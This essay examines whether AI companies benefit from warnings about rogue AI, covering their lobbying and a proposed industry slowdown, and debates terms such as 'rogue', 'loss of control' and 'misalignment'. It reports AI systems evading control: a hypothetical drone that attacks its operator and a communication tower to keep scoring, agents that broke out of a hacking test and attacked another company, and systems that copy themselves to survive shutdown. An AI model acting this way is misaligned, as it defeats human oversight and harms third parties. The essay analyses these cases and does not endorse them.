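Fortune (2024) describes the worry about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving a few large developers at the expense of competition or the public. This can happen even when every company faces the same rule. If testing and licensing cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent.

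In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave critics a good reason to suspect that AI companies gain from warnings about rogue AI. He told a Senate subcommittee that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Asked for specifics, he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, and requiring independent audits, according to HygoNews. These requirements would not apply to a small company until its models approached those of the leaders, which is also when it would start to compete seriously with them. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

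A month later, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents about OpenAI's dealings with European officials. In September 2022 the company had sent them a seven-page paper arguing that its general-purpose models should not count as "high risk" under the AI Act, a label that brought strict requirements for transparency and human oversight. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images could pass for human work. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave powerful general models a shorter list of duties.

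OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the company asks politicians to regulate it and boasts about its safety measures, but opposes proposals to make those measures a legal minimum.

The paper predates Altman's testimony by eight months, so it doesn't show that he was insincere in the Senate. Someone can want strict licenses for future models and light rules for models already on sale. But this combination is convenient for a company, because a rule about a machine that doesn't exist yet costs it very little. The European documents therefore support a narrower suspicion than regulatory capture, namely that companies find it easier to accept rules about future dangers than rules about their current products.

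SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks that Gavin Newsom later vetoed, soon tested that suspicion too. The bill was close to what the warnings seemed to call for. Meta, Microsoft and Google all sent lawmakers lengthy letters about it, and The Markup (2024) counts them among its vocal opponents. OpenAI (2024) also opposed it, arguing in a letter that the federal government should handle national security risks and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision", according to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*. Two former OpenAI employees pointed out that Altman had earlier called for regulation. They thought better of Anthropic, which had listed its concerns, suggested changes, and concluded that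 the bill was probably good on balance, as The Decoder reports.

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that the cost of complying could cripple start-ups. A giant company that wanted to use safety rules against start-ups would have welcomed the bill for that reason. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). Most of the companies fought binding rules when legislators proposed them. Their opposition was still self-interested, but it undermines the claim that companies issued warnings to get such rules.

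### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic looked like the exception until October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which two House members had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to examine AI companies for catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would require the evaluators to have a license, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. One legal analyst predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

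Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Officials would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm to the developer from blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

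The draft would also have overridden state laws on the most advanced AI and stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This suggests a more plausible way for a company to profit from warnings. The warnings persuade the public that a law is needed, and the company then offers legislators a mild one that replaces stricter laws elsewhere. Such a law would protect the whole industry, since newcomers would benefit from it as much as established companies.

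Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on security and on AI systems that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that lawmakers had wanted to see the company's existing proposals as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing people what it is asking for.

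Some of the draft's harshest critics take rogue AI very seriously, and they attacked a company for proposing weak rules. That would be strange if the warnings were only company publicity.

### An agreement to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

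Six days later, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They argue that it is illegal for rivals to agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, and that such an agreement gives customers less for their money. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers trace the coordination to a July statement by senior employees of several AI companies. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

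These are allegations, and the known facts fit an innocent explanation too. A company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, so people who really feared a race would also want everyone to slow down together. Amodei's essay openly asked for a government waiver covering some conversations about safety, which a secret cartel would not usually do. However, Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman said companies needn't wait for an exemption.

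Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every leading company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead, and Karpf thought Anthropic was the leader in September 2026. A shared slowdown is the clearest case in which acting on a warning could protect the companies that issued it. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, doesn't dispute the warning. He said AI "could kill us all" if society leaves its safety to private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies.

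### Trusting the firefighters

Altman's 2023 Senate testimony supports fairly well the claim that warnings help AI companies look like competent guardians. Besides proposing licenses, he said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, and that the model refused harmful requests more reliably than any comparable model in wide use. A senator who heard both points might conclude that AI was dangerous and that OpenAI knew how to handle it.

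Karpf makes the same complaint about Anthropic. He writes that Amodei wants the government to make the whole industry adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already follows. Amodei also proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Karpf answers that banks accept their supervisors only because the government requires them to. If AI companies pay the evaluators, he expects them to act more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. If the companies don't pay them, the evaluators will earn a fraction of what the engineers around them do, and many will eventually apply for jobs at those companies.

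Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since the essay calls on governments to require other leading companies to accept evaluators. But the October draft gave some support to Karpf's fears, because it allowed companies to pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

### What a speaker's interest can show

Many of the people who warned about rogue AI in 2023 had no AI product to sell. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were university professors, and Bengio has done little to make AI companies look like trustworthy guardians. In October 2026, Transformer, which published Hashim's article, quoted Bengio as advising, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies."

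Houser accepts that many people with strong credentials sincerely believe in the danger. She argues that their view became standard in the industry partly because it suited companies, which is a better argument than accusing everyone of lying. A sincere warning can still spread because rich people pay to spread it, and she notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have warned about rogue AI for many years, received millions of dollars from Silicon Valley. But the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, helped write a 2025 bestseller called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a message that a company seeking convenient publicity would be unlikely to choose.

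Even a warning from somebody who profits by it may be true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real, and that a company would warn about it 80 percent of the time if it were. If the company would warn just as often when there was no danger, because warnings are good for business, the reader learns nothing and should stay at 10 percent. If it would give a false warning only 40 percent of the time, the reader should move to

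0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.36) ≈ 18 percent

A warning from a professor with less to gain, who would give a false warning 10 percent of the time, should move the reader's estimate to about 47 percent. The company's interest makes its warning weaker evidence of danger, but the warning still isn't evidence of safety. Readers should discount a company's reassurances in the same way. Yann LeCun worked for Meta when he dismissed the threat, and Meta later opposed SB 1047.

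### Who writes the remedies

A company's self-interest matters much more when the company proposes a law than when it describes a danger. Other people can investigate a danger, as METR's staff did after the July breach, although Houser distrusts them as true believers. Whoever drafts a law decides who inspects the companies, who pays the inspectors and who can stop a release, and these details are easy to miss in a debate about extinction.

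Amodei published a second essay on November 30, asking the government to impose his proposals on all leading AI companies. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. A week later Amodei admitted that the October draft would have overridden too many state laws, and that Anthropic should not have presented it in a form that looked like a complete bill. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (2026), lists what he promised to support.

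| Issue | Anthropic's October draft | What Amodei promised in December |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | They certify themselves, and companies may pay them | Mandatory tests and audits, by evaluators with access like an employee's |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The government has to persuade a federal court | Rules under which a serious safety risk can delay or stop a release |
| State laws | Federal law overrides state laws on advanced AI | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states can go further |
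| AI that improves AI | Some provisions on automated AI research | Waiting periods to slow the process |

The promises are stricter than the draft, but they leave open who would choose and pay the evaluators and who would decide whether a risk was serious. Congress could adopt them all and still give those decisions to officials who don't depend on the companies.

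## Is there a better term than "rogue"?

In early June 2023, headlines reported that a US Air Force drone had gone rogue in a simulation and killed its operator. Nobody had run such a simulation. The story came from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had given at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in May. The society's summary, quoted in Willison (2023), describes a drone ordered to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human had to approve each strike, but its training had reinforced destroying the missiles, so the drone "decided" that refusals were interfering with "its higher mission" and attacked the operator.

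In Hamilton's telling, the designers then penalized the drone for killing the operator, and it instead destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to call off strikes, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023). Hamilton wanted to show his audience that nobody should discuss AI without discussing ethics.

On June 2 an Air Force spokesperson said Hamilton's rogue drone scenario was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Air Force Times, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, 2023). Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, though he still thought the scenario could happen. By then an Instagram video was claiming that the drone "had a mind of its own" (Tuquero, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, 2023).

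### Three headlines for one drone

If the simulation had been real, a headline writer could have presented the machine as a willful agent, made its developers the subject of the sentence, or described only how the software worked.

| Headline | What it adds | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue drone kills operator who stood in its way | The drone acted against the person supervising it | Who trained the drone, and what they rewarded |
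| Air Force builds drone that attacks its own operator | An organization that has to answer for the result | That nobody wanted this, and why it happened |
| Targeting software scored on missile sites selects operator as target | The fault in the scoring | Who chose the scoring, and that the software overrode a human decision |

The first headline makes the drone sound resentful, but it helps readers predict fairly well what would happen next. A reader who thinks the drone is trying to get past the operator's refusals will expect it to attack the tower once it is penalized for attacking the operator. A reader of the third headline can make the same prediction by asking what else would raise the score, and an engineer can learn from it where to start repairs. The second headline is the most useful to a taxpayer or a member of Congress, although it could suggest that the Air Force had wanted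 a drone like this.

A writer can mostly explain what the system did and why in one sentence, without the word "rogue": "An Air Force drone attacked its operator in a simulation because its designers had rewarded it for destroying missile sites and had not penalized it for harming people." That is too long for a headline, but it could open a news story.

None of these versions would have corrected the mistake, which was to report a test that hadn't happened. "Air Force scoring error leads simulated drone to attack operator" would have been just as false, even though it attributes the error to the right people and no motives to the machine. Reporters needed to ask the Air Force whether the test had happened. The word "rogue" may have helped the story spread before anyone asked, but nobody seems to have tested that.

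### How common is human-like language?

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured how often writers describe technology as if it were human. They removed the name of a system from a sentence and had a language model estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score for a sentence is

*A* = ln [*P*(human pronoun, such as "she") ÷ *P*(non-human pronoun, such as "it")]

A score of 0 means the two kinds of pronoun fit equally well, and a score of 1 means a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely.

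The researchers scored the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics, and the headlines and opening lines of nearly 14,000 news articles that cited some of them. News headlines scored higher for human-likeness than abstracts. Over about 15 years, the papers' scores rose, but the headlines' scores showed no statistically significant increase. The data end in 2023, before most of the news about AI agents. Strongly human-like sentences were unusual. In a random sample, the average score was −3.28, which means that "it" and similar words were typically about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she".

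More recent counts show anthropomorphic language spreading among researchers. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) counted abstracts with at least one sentence where a human pronoun fitted better than a non-human one. Between January 2023 and December 2024, the share rose from 34 percent to 40 percent in computer science, and from just over 40 percent to 48 percent among papers that mentioned large language models. Papers about ethics had one of the highest rates in an older collection of language technology papers, so the habit isn't confined to people who want to promote AI.

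Figures like these depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025), people read 49 articles that BBC News, the New York Times and the Register had published in May and June 2023. They found human-like language in 43 of the articles, or 88 percent, but labeled only 7.3 percent of the articles' claims as explicitly human-like, with words such as "understands" or "knows". Another 17.2 percent were ambiguous, with words such as "learned", which specialists use in a technical sense. An average article contained about 15 claims, so a phrase or two was enough to put it among the 88 percent. The study also found that AnthroScore agreed only weakly with the readers' labels for research abstracts (a correlation of 0.19), so results from the two methods aren't comparable.

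Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, reports that researchers led from the university searched a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" or "ChatGPT" next to verbs such as "knows" and "needs". These pairs were less common than earlier research had led them to expect, and many didn't treat the machine as a person. "AI needs more electricity", for instance, no more implies desire than "the car needs petrol" does.

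None of these studies counts the word "rogue" separately, so they can't show how often journalists use it or whether they used it more in 2026.

### What the Associated Press advised

In 2023, the Associated Press (AP) first advised journalists, in the Stylebook that many American newsrooms follow, not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems or give them gendered pronouns. According to Meir, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, the AP also told them to remember that the people who build these systems have their own biases and aims.

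On September 23, 2026, after a summer of stories about AI going rogue, the Stylebook's X account repeated the advice in stronger terms, writing that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand".

A month later Anika Collier Navaroli took up the advice in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*. She compares the breach of Hugging Face to a child in her family getting onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on a previous vacation how hotels choose passwords, which nobody would describe as escaping containment. She thinks journalists who borrow AI companies' human-like language help those companies avoid accountability for flaws that people designed. She repeats the AP's suggestion that journalists explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and who it could affect.

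The hotel story shows how silly the vocabulary can sound, but it is an awkward comparison for someone defending the AP. Navaroli credits the child with "a ton of motivation", which the AP says machines don't have. Guessing a Wi-Fi password is also much less serious than breaking into another company's servers. The AP's four questions are more useful than the comparison, because a reporter can answer them without deciding whether a machine has a mind.

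The AP accepts some words that treat software as active. In May 2026 it added an entry for "AI agent", a term for systems "designed to act autonomously" for a person or institution, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026). The AP tells journalists who use the term to explain what the system is for.

### Bender and Inie's method

Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie would replace "AI agent" too. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (January 2026), they argue that describing AI in human terms oversells it and hides the people responsible for it. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead himself before anyone else. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and then trying to convince people that it understood something.

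The practical guide *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (June 2026) has three steps: notice the human-like word, find an alternative, and get used to using it. It sorts the words by what each attributes to the machine, such as thought, emotion, communication or agency, and rewrites phrases to say what people use the system for. "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT", and a chatbot that is "good at" something becomes "good for" it. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "probabilistic automation". For "AI agent" the guide proposes "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because its acronym sounds unpleasant, and invites readers to suggest better terms.

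The method works well for the students because they chose to use ChatGPT, and the new sentence makes that clear. It works less well when a system does something that nobody chose. "OpenAI used its models to attack Hugging Face" attributes the attack to people, but falsely suggests that they ordered it. "OpenAI ran a test in which its models attacked Hugging Face" is accurate, but it still describes the models as the attackers.

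Replacing "goal" with "success condition", another of their suggestions, causes a more serious problem. A success condition is whatever the designers count as success, but people who worry about rogue AI need to describe a system that behaves as if it were aiming at something else. In the July breach, for example, agents spent days preparing for a check that the scorer didn't make. "Success condition" can describe the scorer but not the agents' behavior. "What the system acts as if it were trying to achieve" is clumsy, but it keeps the distinction without claiming that the machine wants anything.

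Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and critic whom Navaroli recommends, offers a shorter alternative. In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, he retells the breach as a series of decisions by OpenAI, which turned off safeguards, set impossible tasks, and left the models an indirect route to the internet. He calls the result 'Less "rogue," more "off leash."' This is still an animal metaphor, but it implies an owner, so readers will naturally ask who let go of the leash. The term would poorly describe a system that got past active safeguards.

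Salvaggio also points out that "1,200 agents" sounds like 1,200 different systems, when each was a separately running copy of a model. Nearly all were copies of the same model, so they were likely to make similar mistakes. A company that uses one copy to check another's work may therefore get less protection than the word "agents" suggests.

### Was the AP too categorical?

Several people who work on AI thought the Stylebook had gone beyond its expertise. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic, who doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AI systems clearly think and understand. He argued that any definition of thinking must be bad if it excludes systems able to solve Millennium Problems, which are among the most famous problems in mathematics.

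Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made a more modest objection. He noted that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and he wrote that people routinely use such words "without literal commitment". In his view, a writer can say that a computer understands a command without having a theory about its mind. The example is a little unfair, because readers know that Optimus Prime is a fictional character whom the filmmakers gave feelings. They may not know how literally to take a sentence about a real chatbot.

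The AP's sentence combines four claims that need different evidence, and experts agree much more about the claim on feeling than about the other three. The AP could have left these claims out and written, "Describe what the system did, and don't assume that it has thoughts or feelings." This would give reporters the same instructions without treating the philosophical questions as settled.

All three objectors work for companies that sell AI, but that doesn't explain their views very well. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) describes an earlier quarrel over the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's account of the breach, in which he called groups of agents "civilizations". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also works at Google DeepMind, wanted safety researchers to drop loaded words such as "suicide" and "self-sacrificing". The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Patel's account "dangerously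 misleading", though he agreed that the agents had done bad things and that companies needed much better ways to test and contain them.

Shevlin replied to critics of human-like language that "insufficient anthropomorphism" also has dangers, since people who think of these systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a November 2026 column in Editor and Publisher, Chad Davis warns that human terms can exaggerate the threat. Both could be right about different readers. An engineer who sees a system as only a tool may leave a test unwatched over a weekend, while a newspaper reader who pictures a resentful robot may worry about the wrong things.

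### Loss of control and misalignment

Officials often prefer "loss of control" to "rogue AI", and researchers often prefer "misalignment". The International AI Safety Report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. A system is misaligned when its behavior, or the goal it seems to pursue, doesn't match what people intended.

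| Term | Cause | Responsibility | The machine's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | The system's own goals | Sounds like the machine's, unless the writer names a developer | It acts against people and may resist them |
| Loss of control | Left open | Somebody had control and lost it, but the term doesn't say who | It may resist, or people may simply stop supervising it |
| Misalignment | A mismatch between behavior and intentions | Points to design and training, but not to a particular company | It does something unintended, which may be trivial |

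The terms cover different cases, so they aren't interchangeable. The hospital software that underestimated how sick black patients were was misaligned, but people could have switched it off at any time. If a government gradually handed its decisions to computers until no official could take them back, it would have lost control without any machine misbehaving. ChaosGPT was following its user's instruction to destroy humanity, so whether it was misaligned depends on whose intentions count.

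"Misalignment" fits the July breach best of the three terms. OpenAI could stop its agents once it noticed them, so the breach meets neither the report's definition of loss of control nor the 2023 definition of rogue AI.

Technical terms can mislead too. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni argue that words such as "alignment" and "agent" have both a narrow technical meaning and broader human associations, and that people in AI often rely on both. They call this "strategic polysemy" in the abstract of a 2026 paper, which appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). For example, calling a model "aligned" can suggest that it shares our values when its developers have shown only that it passed their tests.

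Such associations matter more in a law than in a headline. Experiments have found that wording has little effect on whom ordinary readers blame, but Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that calling a program's output its "judgement" can weaken accountability, and that terms policymakers use informally may later shape legal definitions and duties. Legislators can avoid the problem by writing the duty directly, as in "The developer must be able to shut the system down", which works whichever of the three terms appears in the bill's title.

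### Why keep a separate word?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rogue AI differs from other hazards in a way that a neutral word could hide. They write that oil spills and nuclear contamination are hard to clean up but don't actively resist efforts to contain them. An AI system with its own goals would be "actively adversarial". For example, it might make many backup copies of itself in case people deactivated some of them.

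This difference affects how people should prepare. An oil company can test a floating barrier in a tank and expect oil to behave much the same way at sea. A developer testing an off switch can't be as confident, because a system that acts as if it were avoiding shutdown might comply during the test but not afterwards. The developer has to ask, as a security team would, how the system could get around each safeguard. "Accident" and "malfunction" don't suggest that kind of planning, and neither does "misalignment", because it covers too many harmless mistakes.

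Hendrycks and colleagues overstate their case when they say that such systems would be adversarial "unlike other hazards". Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, and doctors plan for this without assuming that the bacteria have motives. The example partly supports the argument, because it shows that something without motives can defeat countermeasures. But it also shows that a warning about resistance doesn't need a word for disobedient people, since the term doctors use, "drug-resistant", is plainly descriptive and alarming enough.

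The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising systems properly, from active loss of control, in which a system behaves in ways that undermine human control. "Active loss of control" could replace "rogue AI" in a safety plan or a law, and it covers most of what Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep. It is less natural in conversation, and people who have used "rogue AI" since 2023 may reasonably keep using it if they define it.

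Journalists reporting a particular event rarely need a name for the whole category. The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline from July, "OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue", has 11 words. The alternative "OpenAI agents break out of hacking test and attack another company" is the same length, names the developer, and describes the agents getting past a barrier without implying anything about what they wanted.
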